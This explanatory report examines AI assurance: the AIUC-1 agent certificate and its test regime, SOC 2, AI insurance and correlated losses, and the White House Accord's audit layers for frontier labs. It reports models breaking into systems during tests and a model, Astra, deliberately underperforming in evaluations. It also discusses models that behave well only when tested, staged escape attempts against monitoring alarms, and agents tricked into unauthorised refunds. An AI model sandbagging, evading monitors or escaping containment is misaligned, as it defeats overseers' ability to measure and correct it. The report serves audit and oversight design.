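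Christopher Thomas of Britain's Alan Turing Institute told the same panel that customers have very little scope to question foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products, and must rely more on trust. He said that standards bodies had spent a decade on trustworthy AI without really engaging with how to govern these models. Meanwhile, national AI safety institutes had been testing the most advanced ones. Thomas wanted the standards bodies to use the institutes' findings, and the institutes to learn from the standards bodies' long experience with engineering safety. A bank that wants such findings to count in a tender can write them into its own pass-or-fail conditions without waiting for a new standard.

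## The AIUC-1 certificate and the role of insurers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a vendor manages its AI, so a bank that wants to know how well a particular AI agent behaves needs other evidence. AIUC-1 is meant to supply that evidence. It is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents. AIUC-1 refers to weapons misuse more explicitly than most enterprise frameworks do, but a company selling an agent can meet its requirements on this with very little work of its own.

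### Who wrote it

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* dates the first release of AIUC-1 to mid-2025. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, writes in the post *AIUC $40m* that AIUC has raised $40 million and that one of its founders was Anthropic's first product hire.

Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company whose product holds the certificate, lists Stanford, MIT, the Cloud Security Alliance, the American research organisation MITRE and the law firm Orrick as partners in developing the standard. A website titled AIUC-1 names individual contributors, including Anthropic's deputy head of information security and staff from Cisco, Microsoft and Visa. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, credits a consortium of more than 60 "enterprise security leaders".

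Corporate security leaders naturally think first about what AI could do to their own companies. Chang, Anderson and colleagues, writing for Cisco and AIUC, illustrate the need for the standard with chatbots that swear and agents that delete a company's code. They also cite an EY survey in which 64% of companies with revenue above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures.

### Six domains

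The July 2026 release has 51 requirements, compared with the 49 that LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists for the January version. AIUC attached the July text to its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | The agent does not show one customer another's prescriptions |
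| Security | 10 | Outside testers try to trick the agent |
| Safety | 12 | The agent does not insult customers or give risky advice |
| Reliability | 4 | The agent does not invent refund rules |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves any change of model |
| Society | 2 | The agent does not help anyone make a virus |

One accountability requirement is that sellers check how the AI laboratories they buy from handle data, security and legal compliance. The check does not cover the model's dangerous capabilities.

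### From audit to insurance policy

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a seller "should" have and supplementary ones that it "may" have. A few whole requirements are optional. AIUC's filing uses the example of unauthorised refunds, which also shows how a pharmacy agent could get its certificate.

1. *Scope.* The seller identifies the agent, the tools it can use and the setting it works in.
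2. *Audit.* An accredited auditor checks the controls. The seller shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that there are limits on refunds, and that logs record every attempt. Human approval of sensitive payments is supplementary.
3. *Testing.* Testers try to make the agent pay unauthorised refunds, open restricted data and take decisions outside its job.
4. *Certificate.* AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.
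5. *Repetition.* Testers come back at least every three months, and the seller goes through a reassessment each year.
6. *Insurance.* The seller can pair the certificate with AI-specific insurance, according to Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026). The standard is voluntary and so is the insurance.

Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, reviews the code, settings and logs of the product that customers use. The agent must then be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. These checks provide much better evidence than a written policy.

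Mindgard says there are more than 5,000 test scenarios, updated every quarter. If an agent passed 5,000 scenarios without a failure, the tester could be 95% confident, by the same arithmetic as for the pharmacy's filter, that similar attacks would succeed less than 0.06% of the time. But real attackers look for one trick that works and repeat it, rather than choosing attacks at random. The published requirements also set no maximum failure rate, so a buyer needs the test results as well as the certificate.

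### What "Safety" and "Society" cover

In AIUC-1, the "Safety" domain is mostly about what an agent writes. It lists distressed or angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception as harmful outputs. It also covers outputs outside the agent's job, such as political discussion and healthcare advice. Recommending a dangerous dose would count as high-risk advice, so the domain includes some physical harm. Misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons comes under "Society".

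| | Safety | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | A rude, biased or risky answer | A cyberattack or a weapon |
| Who suffers it | Mainly the agent's users | Mainly outsiders |
| The seller's own safeguards | Expected | Supplementary |
| Tests by outsiders | At least every three months | None specified |
| Main evidence | Records of the seller's controls and test results for the agent | The laboratory's test results for its model |

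Outside testers must therefore check every quarter whether the pharmacy's agent gives angry replies. The quarterly tests cover attacks on the agent, harmful outputs, outputs outside its job, invented facts, misuse of tools and "customer-defined risk". A tester trying to trick the agent might well ask about weapons, but is not required to check whether it would help with a nerve agent.

Buyers can get round this through the customer-defined category, which covers whatever the vendor's own list of risks identifies as high-risk. The pharmacy chain could ask the vendor to add requests for help with weapons to that list, and outside testers would then have to test for them every quarter. The tests would show whether the agent refuses such requests, which is easier to establish than how much its model could help a determined attacker.

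### Complying with someone else's test results

F001, on cyber misuse, and F002, on catastrophic misuse, have almost the same wording. Both require the seller to "implement or document guardrails" against the misuse. Under F002, the only thing a seller should have is "Results of testing from foundation model developer on CBRN capabilities and mitigations". F001 has the same line for offensive cyber capabilities. The seller "may" also detect and block dangerous requests.

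So a vendor can apparently comply by documenting the laboratory's tests and safeguards, without adding any of its own. Neither requirement specifies what the test results must show. OpenAI has published results in which GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and has described the safeguards it added. A vendor whose agent runs on Astra could file those documents under F001, even though they show that the model would be exceptionally dangerous if misused.

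Starting with the laboratory's results makes sense because a firm that sells pharmacy software could not sensibly repeat the weapons tests. F002 also means the vendor has a document on file that few purchasing departments would think to request. It is close to the question missing from IBM's list, and the bank in the earlier example could use it as its pass-or-fail condition.

But AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that tests of a model do not establish whether a particular deployment has the right settings and controls. If a vendor retrained the model, turned off a filter or opened the agent to anonymous visitors, the laboratory's results would no longer apply to the product. AIUC lists retraining and new safety settings among the changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent. A stronger F002 would therefore require both the laboratory's results and a check that the vendor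 had not weakened the laboratory's safeguards.

### Whether loss of control appears

None of the 51 requirements mentions loss of control, or agents that resist shutdown or hide what they are doing. The closest ones require sellers to prevent agents from acting beyond their authority and to restrict the tools agents can call. These controls would also limit the damage that a misaligned agent could do.

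AIUC-1 makes it optional to let users pause, stop or redirect an agent. AIUC recommends more to banks, proposing in its filing that staff be able to pause an agent and that someone test whether the pause works. The standard does require plans for responding to failures, and gives freezing the system as an example of a response.

Quarterly tests would probably not expose an agent that behaves well only during testing, since even OpenAI's own evaluations could miss Astra's deliberate underperformance. The list of harmful outputs includes "deception", but the word appears beside angry and offensive replies, so it most naturally means misleading a customer.

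AIUC also advises banks not to rely on an agent's written reasoning, because it may not match what the agent did. AIUC prefers records of the agent's inputs, tool calls and actions. That is good advice for settling a dispute over a refund, but an investigator who suspected misalignment would want the reasoning too. The standard lists reasoning, where available, among the supplementary records.

### SOC 2 and "business risk"

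The AIUC-1 website quotes Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, as wanting "a SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a report that many American companies request before they trust a software supplier with their data. An independent accountant examines the supplier's controls under rules from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. The examination considers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

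A supplier can choose which of these areas to include besides security. It can also choose between a type 1 report, which covers the design of its controls on one date, and a type 2 report, which also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier promises to remove former employees' access within a day. The accountant would check that a suitable procedure exists for a type 1 report, and for a type 2 report would also take a sample of people who left and check when each lost access. Neither report would show whether the chatbot recommends safe doses.

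In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a certification for AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI.

The combination is useful because the two parts check different things. An agent might resist every attempt to trick it while its supplier leaves customer records open to former staff, or the supplier might protect its records well while the agent is easily tricked. But "business risk" normally means risk to the business, so an outbreak that began with a certified agent's help would count as one for the seller mainly if someone traced it back and sued.

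The AIUC-1 part presumably still includes F001 and F002, so it should cover weapons misuse. An accountant can confirm that a seller has the laboratory's test results on file, but judging whether those results are reassuring would take a biologist or a security specialist, and F002 does not require one.

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. Its draft criteria add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. These guide the accountant and are not separate requirements. The AICPA will take comments until January 15, 2027, and the criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027, though accountants could adopt them earlier.

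These additions would make an ordinary SOC 2 report more informative about AI. They cover deployment-level risks and attacks on the supplier's own system, and Umesh's summary of them includes neither weapons misuse nor loss of control. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, describes a second consultation, on how suppliers describe their systems in the report. The system description matters to buyers because it shows the report's scope.

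### Why insurers fear losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when customers' misfortunes have little to do with one another. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $10 million, and each policy has a 1% chance of a full loss in a year. The expected loss is:

1,000 × 1% × $10 million = $100 million

If the losses are independent, the insurer will have about ten claims in most years. If one cause produces all the losses, the insurer will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other.

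| | Independent losses | Simultaneous losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Most likely year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Chance of losing more than $200 million | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Size of the loss in a 1-in-100 year | A little under $200 million | $10 billion |

An insurer that collected $150 million a year in premiums would make a comfortable profit in the first case. In the second, it would need about 67 years of premiums to pay for one bad year, which has a nearly 10% chance of happening within the first ten years.

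AI agents could cause many insured losses at once because so many of them run on the same few models. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 insured agents use one laboratory's model, and a faulty update causes a full loss at one in ten of them. The insurer owes 60 × $10 million = $600 million, six times its expected loss of $100 million for the year, although most of its customers were unaffected.

AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to encourage banks and regulators to track how many institutions depend on the same model, agent platform or data source. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC's own certificate, because its tests may miss the same weakness in every agent that passes.

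### Exclusions and current cover

Many ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer might have to pay for AI losses it didn't account for when setting premiums. Since 2025 some insurers have tried to exclude such losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect directors.

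The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Chubb, another large insurer, was willing to cover some AI risks but excluded incidents that would affect many clients at the same time.

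These filings don't show how many policies now exclude AI, since an insurer can have approved exclusion wording and never use it. A company has to read its own policies to find out whether they exclude AI.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. The policy can pay out when a model's performance falls well below its initial level. For example, if a pharmacy's chatbot dropped from 95% correct answers to 85%, such a policy might cover the resulting claims. AIUC's insurance is for AI agents. All these risks are much easier to insure than the misuse of a model to develop weapons, because an insurer can measure a chatbot's accuracy and estimate what a wrong answer costs.

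### Whether premiums reward safety

Neely is optimistic about AI insurance. He argues that underwriters who price the risk of jailbreaks, invented facts and data leaks will discipline companies faster than any framework, so that "the premium becomes the audit". In his view, companies will not be able to deploy an agent that nobody will insure.

In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, which gave factory owners a reason to maintain them. Insurance could similarly give sellers a reason to prevent wrong refunds by AI agents. Suppose an agent's wrong refunds cost $100,000 a year on average, and a control that costs $20,000 a year would halve them. An insurer that covers those losses could cut the premium by up to $50,000, leaving the seller as much as $30,000 better off. The insurer could use AIUC's tests to check whether the control works,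 which it could not do with a questionnaire.

Boilers, however, exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and one explosion did not cause others. Insurers of AI agents have much less evidence. If uncertified agents had a 1% yearly chance of a serious loss and certification halved it, a group of 100 certified agents would have about a 61% chance of a year without any such losses. If certification did nothing, the chance would be about 37%. A loss-free first year would therefore be weak evidence that the certificate works. Insurers have no claims history for catastrophes, so they have to rely on judgment.

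A cap on the policy greatly weakens the incentive to prevent the worst harms. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of 0.05% × $10 billion = $5 million of harm a year. But an insurer with a $10 million cap would save only 0.05% × $10 million = $5,000 a year, and would not reduce the premium by more than that. If the safeguard cost $100,000, the seller would have little financial reason to buy it, even though it would prevent 50 times that much harm. Victims would bear much of the damage above the cap, since the seller probably could not pay for it either.

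Neely gives a similar example, in which a $20 coding agent causes $200 million of damage. A $10 million policy would leave $190 million of that uninsured. Higher caps would help, but insurers are reluctant to offer them while one faulty model could trigger hundreds of claims at once.

A company can use an agent without insurance and bear the risk itself, and one that has not read its policies may already be doing so. Neely's prediction would be more convincing if large customers required cover in their contracts. His advice to ask who insures a vendor's AI, and what the insurer has excluded, is useful either way.

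AIUC's commercial interest is another reason for caution. The company writes the standard, runs the recurring tests, issues the certificate and offers the insurance, although outside firms do the audits. It discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance and says certificates should never replace a bank's own judgment. Still, it earns more if more sellers get certified, and a test that many products failed would be harder to sell.

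Sellers value the certificate partly as marketing, and three have each claimed to be first in a fairly narrow category. KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four firm with a certified AI capability. Fieldguide called itself the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work, and the software company BlackLine called itself the first for "agentic" financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

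Insurance could partly correct this conflict of interest. An ordinary certifier keeps its fee even if a certified product fails. If it also insured the product, it would have to pay for the failure, which would give it a reason to test properly, at least for losses below the cap. But this works only if AIUC bears the losses. A company that arranges insurance may pass most of the risk to other insurers and keep a commission, so a buyer who treats the insurance as a sign of AIUC's confidence should check who would pay the claims.

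## How the White House Accord brings auditors to frontier models

The certificates and audits that companies buy mostly cover software vendors and their products. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which brings similar checks to the companies that train the most powerful models. It uses the auditors' language of controls and independent assessment, but applies it to dangers that most enterprise frameworks barely mention, such as biological threats and models that hack.

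### What the six companies signed

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has its own frontier framework, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests.

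In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to "self-police". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the same event that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

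Each company promises four layers of checks. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording.

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
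2. *An internal checking team.* This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended.
4. *An independent board committee.* Directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

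Suppose a laboratory's internal controls for testing a new model are a closed network and software that raises an alarm if the model tries to reach the internet. The checking team stages 200 escape attempts, finds that the alarm missed six, and has the engineers repair it. The outside auditor then stages different attempts and reads the records of past alarms. If the auditor reports that the engineers switched the alarm off for a week to speed up testing, the board committee has to find out who allowed it.

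These checks are much more useful if the people doing them work separately. Suppose 100 of a laboratory's controls are faulty and the checking team finds 80 of them. If the auditor independently finds 80% of the other 20, only four go undetected. But if the auditor tests only the controls on the team's list, using the team's methods, the audit may find none of the rest.

The accord deals with model-level risk and covers both training and release, which some of the laboratories' own frameworks do not do consistently. The words "areas like" leave room for other dangers, but the accord sets no level of ability at which a company would have to stop. A company whose monitoring showed that its model was extremely skilled in biology could therefore continue without breaking its promise.

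### The deadlines of December and January

The accord set no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told the laboratories to report rogue behaviour by their models. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American companies' financial reporting, so he should know the corporate version of these checks well.

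The task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House statement for these dates.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
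| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the meeting, names no auditor appointed by any of the companies.

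The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. An early start might help, since an experienced auditor could warn the company that a standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

The auditor's job also seems to have changed between September and December. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors the models every day becomes one of the controls, so somebody else would need to check the auditor's work. The December wording may be imprecise, but the companies will have to define the auditor's role when they write their contracts.

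### How companies check their financial controls

The accord closely resembles the way American companies guard against false accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, a requirement Cunningham (2025) discussed in testimony to Congress.

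In a simple financial control, one employee enters a $50,000 payment, a second approves it, and a third compares the company's records with the bank statement. An employee who wanted to steal the money would need help from the other two. Internal auditors check that people follow the procedure, the outside auditor tests a sample of payments, and a committee of independent directors hears from both.

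| Layer of the accord | Financial counterpart | What financial rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Procedures such as separate approval of payments | Managers must assess the controls every year and publish the result |
| Internal checking team | Internal audit | Professional standards for internal auditors |
| External auditor or evaluator | A registered accounting firm | Registration, inspections and limits on selling other services to the client |
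| Independent board committee | The audit committee | A legal test of the directors' independence, and power to appoint the auditor |

The accord lacks most of what is in the right-hand column. Its four layers do not specify who chooses the outside auditor. In a listed company, the audit committee chooses the auditor so that executives cannot easily replace one who annoys them.

Others had suggested this model before the accord. *Financial assurance*, part of the US agency NTIA's work on holding AI companies accountable, quotes a commenter who called the financial reporting system "a valuable skeleton" for AI. As NTIA describes that system, one body writes the standards, and a certified outside professional reviews claims that a company's managers have formally certified.

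### What carries over to AI

Separation of duties carries over easily from financial controls to frontier models. The researchers who want to release a model should not be the only people who decide whether it passed its safety tests, just as the employee who enters a payment should not approve it.

The demand for evidence also applies to frontier models. An auditor could take 50 of OpenAI's past top-priority alerts and check the records to see whether staff handled each one within the company's 30-minute limit. Anthropic's promise to publish certain risk analyses within 30 days would be just as easy to check. Both checks are useful, and neither requires the auditor to know what a safe model is.

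Reporting lines are the third thing laboratories could copy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, so that executives cannot hold back bad news. It argues that such a team, if designed for frontier AI, could complement outside evaluations and give boards and regulators more confidence in a company's controls on catastrophic risk.

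The accord's internal team would have to find faults and also make sure they get fixed. That gives the team more influence, but it may later have to judge repairs that it ordered itself. Companies usually avoid this by keeping their risk team separate from the internal auditors who check it. The accord doesn't require this separation but allows it, since the board committee hears from both internal auditors and the people who run the controls.

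### What does not carry over

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against agreed accounting rules, and they have a working idea of how large an error matters. They often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $20 million for a company that earns $400 million before tax. A control that could let through an error of that size is a serious weakness, even if no such error has occurred.

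Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI, and SaferAI's researchers found no company that had set one for itself. The accord's phrase "operating as intended" requires no such figure, because it lets the company decide what is intended. If a laboratory builds a filter to block 90% of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and it blocks 90%, an auditor would have to say that the filter is operating as intended. Whether letting through the other 10% is acceptable depends on how much the model's answers would help, and testing the filter would not show that.

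Frontier models also change faster than most accounting systems. A financial auditor can give an opinion on a company's controls at the end of the year and expect most of them to still exist in March. OpenAI's Astra went from first announcement to release in 27 days, so a six-week review that began on the day of the announcement would have ended 15 days after the release. Auditors of frontier models therefore need to review models during development or examine the process that every model goes through.

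A more unusual difficulty is that a model may behave better when it is being tested. Dishonest employees do this too, which is why financial auditors sometimes count a warehouse's stock without warning. The stock stays the same during the count, but Astra could hide its abilities from OpenAI's evaluations when told to.

This weakens the statistics that auditors rely on. As with the pharmacy's filter, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally support an upper limit of about 0.1% on how often the model misbehaves. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of them, only the other 300 are informative, and the limit rises to about 1%. The auditor would not know which 300 they were, or even that there was a problem. Records of real use would help, but they contain customers' private conversations, and a model that hides what it is doing may leave few signs in them.

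Financial audits are also backed by law, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord is only a moral promise, so an AI company that breaks it faces legal penalties only if its conduct also violates a law such as California's.

AI auditing could improve over time, as financial auditing did. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to supervise auditors, replaced its early standard on internal controls within a few years, after companies complained about the cost. But financial auditors at least began with a standard, which defined an auditor as a public accounting firm registered with the board and the people who work for it.

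### How EY explained the accord to boards

EY was already advising corporate boards on AI before the accord. In a February memorandum, *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, Henderson and Smith (2026) told directors that AI affected strategy, talent and risk. They wanted boards to help companies use AI for growth, keep the skills they need, and make someone accountable for how they use AI and what the AI produces.

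EY responded to the accord within two days. Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues (2026) argued on October 1 in *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* that "trust must now be proven". EY introduced the article as advice on how enterprises can build trust through governance, controls, independent assurance and board oversight. Except for general governance, these are the accord's own layers, but EY recommends them to companies that did not sign the accord and mostly do not train frontier models.

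In November, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) addressed directors specifically in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. According to EY's summary, the article shows how boards can strengthen AI governance "through more active oversight".

Neither summary mentions weapons, hacking or loss of control, although the October one refers to autonomous systems. Summaries leave out most of an article, so they are better evidence of what EY thinks will attract directors than of everything it told them. Still, a director who read only these summaries would learn that the accord is about oversight, but not that it is about biological threats and models that break into computers.

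The catastrophic risks tend to drop out when a company that doesn't train models copies the accord. Suppose the pharmacy chain's board did so. Its controls would cover wrong doses and leaked prescriptions, its internal auditors would check them, an outside firm would test the filter on questions about doses, and a committee of directors would read the reports. All of this would be worthwhile. But because the chain trains no models, it would have nothing to monitor under biosecurity and would probably delete that line, keeping the accord's structure without the dangers it was meant to address.

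From January, the pharmacy chain could ask its supplier, the laboratory behind its chatbot, who audits it, what the auditor examined and whether the laboratory has fixed the problems the auditor found. The laboratory could decline to answer, because under the accord the auditor's findings go to the board committee, not to customers.

EY sells independent assurance, so it has a commercial interest in telling boards that they need it. But its UK head of technology risk has warned about the limits of such assurance for AI models.

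### Schellman's objection

The accord requires an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not define who qualifies or what "independent" means. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap. The article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

Her main worry is that two laboratories could keep the same promise with very different audits. Suppose one hires eight specialists for ten weeks, and the other hires two people to read its policies for a week. At $10,000 per person per week, the first audit costs $800,000 and the second $20,000. Both laboratories could truthfully announce that an independent auditor had assessed their controls.

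Desai also describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests what it was asked to test and issues a favourable report. The firm's objectivity is doubtful if it helped to design the controls, and customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system even if the largest risks were outside the scope. She wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before they start, publish their methods and accept independent reviews of their work. She also proposes minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation.

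She thinks the real test will come when an assessor finds something the developer doesn't want to hear, such as a serious cybersecurity weakness in a model. The developer might dispute the finding or try to narrow the scope, and the assessor would need enough independence to stand by the evidence. Even in her version, the developer decides whether the finding should delay a release.

Other firms have made similar arguments. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues for rules partly because they would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal proposed third-party oversight in July, two months before the accord, and declared an interest like Schellman's.

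These firms would gain from the rules they recommend. Schellman, for example, is already accredited, so it would benefit if accreditation were required. But anyone can see the gap in the accord by reading its text. The more serious risk is that rules demanding the credentials established audit firms already hold might exclude small research groups that know much more about how models misbehave. Desai partly accepts this, since she says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

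Business ties will make independence hard to define. At least three of the Big Four have deals with Anthropic, one of the companies that now needs an auditor. Research groups can also have ties, for example if they depend on a laboratory for access to unreleased models or their staff hope to work there later.

### What frontier evaluators would add

AVERI, a research institute that works on independent auditing of AI laboratories, has proposed more thorough audits that cover the whole company rather than a single model. Auditors would examine how the company uses models internally before release, how well it protects its information, and how it makes decisions about safety. An audit of one released model would miss all of these, and some of the laboratories' worst risks could arise inside the company.

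AVERI also proposes AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know what an audit can and cannot conclude. The lowest level involves audits over a limited period, while the highest would require continuous checks that could withstand deception. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This would help with the problem of the $20,000 audit, because the cheap report would have to carry a low level or none. The level would not show whether the model is safe, because a thorough audit can find that a company's safeguards are poor.

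The two sides agree on more than one might expect, but they begin from different places.

| | Desai | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Safeguards within a clearly stated scope | The whole organisation, including internal use, security and safety decisions |
| Skills | Knowledge of model behaviour and attacks, combined with experience of controls and evidence | Enough technical expertise to interpret a laboratory's confidential information |
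| Access | Sufficient evidence, and freedom to report unfavourable findings | Deep and secure access to information that is not public |
| How a reader can judge the audit | Published methods, scope and limitations | A standard assurance level |
| Who checks the auditors | Independent quality reviewers, and accreditors where appropriate | Credible oversight, backed by clear rules on liability |

OpenAI's alerts show why an audit needs both kinds of skill. An accountant could establish that staff dealt with all 50 sampled alerts within 30 minutes, but the sample contains only cases that the monitor flagged. A specialist in model behaviour would test what a model could do without setting off an alert, but might not think to check whether someone had filled in the times afterwards.

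Access will probably be harder to settle. "Sufficient evidence" could mean documents that the laboratory has selected, while deep access could include unreleased models, training records and staff interviews. Laboratories have good reason to be careful, because a thief might steal a model's weights from an auditor. Auditors could reduce that risk by working on the laboratory's own computers. The accord guarantees no particular access, so each auditor will have to negotiate it with the company that pays its fee.

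There may also be too few qualified auditors. AVERI calls for rapid growth in their number and for research into making AI systems easier to audit. All six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the same date, four weeks after the December meeting. The large accounting firms have the staff but limited experience of testing frontier models, and the groups with that experience are small. A joint team seems the obvious answer, though the firms would have to agree on who signs the conclusion and who is liable if it is wrong.

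Mascellino reports that the signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. It makes sense to involve them, since their engineers know the models best. But American accountants also set their own standards for auditing listed companies until 2002, when Congress gave that job to the PCAOB because it no longer trusted the profession to supervise itself. The accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Until then, the laboratories can write the standards, choose the auditors and decide how much of the results to publish.

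## Which risks the frameworks include and omit

The White House Accord requires checks on biological threats and hacking, but few corporate buyers ask about either. Buyers constantly ask about leaked prescriptions and invented refund rules, which the laboratories' own frameworks do not cover. A risk-by-risk comparison of the main frameworks shows little overlap between these two sets of concerns.

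### Ten risks compared

The table below covers five catastrophic risks and five business risks. The ratings are an original reading of the documents, not a published score, and another reader might change some of them. Each cell has one of four values:

- *Absent*: the framework neither names the risk nor describes it closely enough that a reader would think of it.
- *Named*: the framework names or describes the risk, but any action is optional.
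- *Control required*: a company that follows the whole framework has to do something about the risk.
- *Tested*: someone has to test the AI for the risk.

The table counts sample controls and suggested actions as optional. Where a column combines several organisations, the cell shows the strongest treatment any of them gives the risk. "Laboratories" means Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Risk | Gartner | Big Four | IBM Atlas | NIST | AIUC-1 | Accord | Laboratories |
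|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | Absent | Named | Named | Named | Control required | Control required | Tested |
| Offensive cyber capability | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Control required | Control required | Tested |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Control required | Tested |
| Automated AI research | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tested |
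| Model theft | Absent | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Control required |
| Data leaks | Control required | Named | Named | Tested | Control required | Absent | Absent |
| False outputs | Control required | Named | Named | Tested | Tested | Absent | Absent |
| Bias | Named | Named | Named | Tested | Tested | Absent | Absent |
| Hostile instructions hidden in inputs | Control required | Named | Named | Tested | Tested | Absent | Absent |
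| Legal breaches | Named | Named | Named | Control required | Control required | Absent | Absent |

The table has 25 cells for catastrophic risks and 25 for business risks across the five enterprise frameworks, from Gartner to AIUC-1. In each group, 12 cells are marked "named", meaning that the framework mentions the risk but doesn't require a control or a test for it. The frameworks require a control or a test in all of the other 13 business cells. In the other 13 catastrophic cells, they omit the risk in 11 and require a control in only two. Both of these requirements are in AIUC-1, and a seller can meet them by filing a laboratory's test results.

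The enterprise frameworks mention catastrophic risks more often than one might expect but almost never require anyone to act on them. A risk officer who searched the documents for "biological" would find several matches and could easily overestimate how much protection the frameworks provide.

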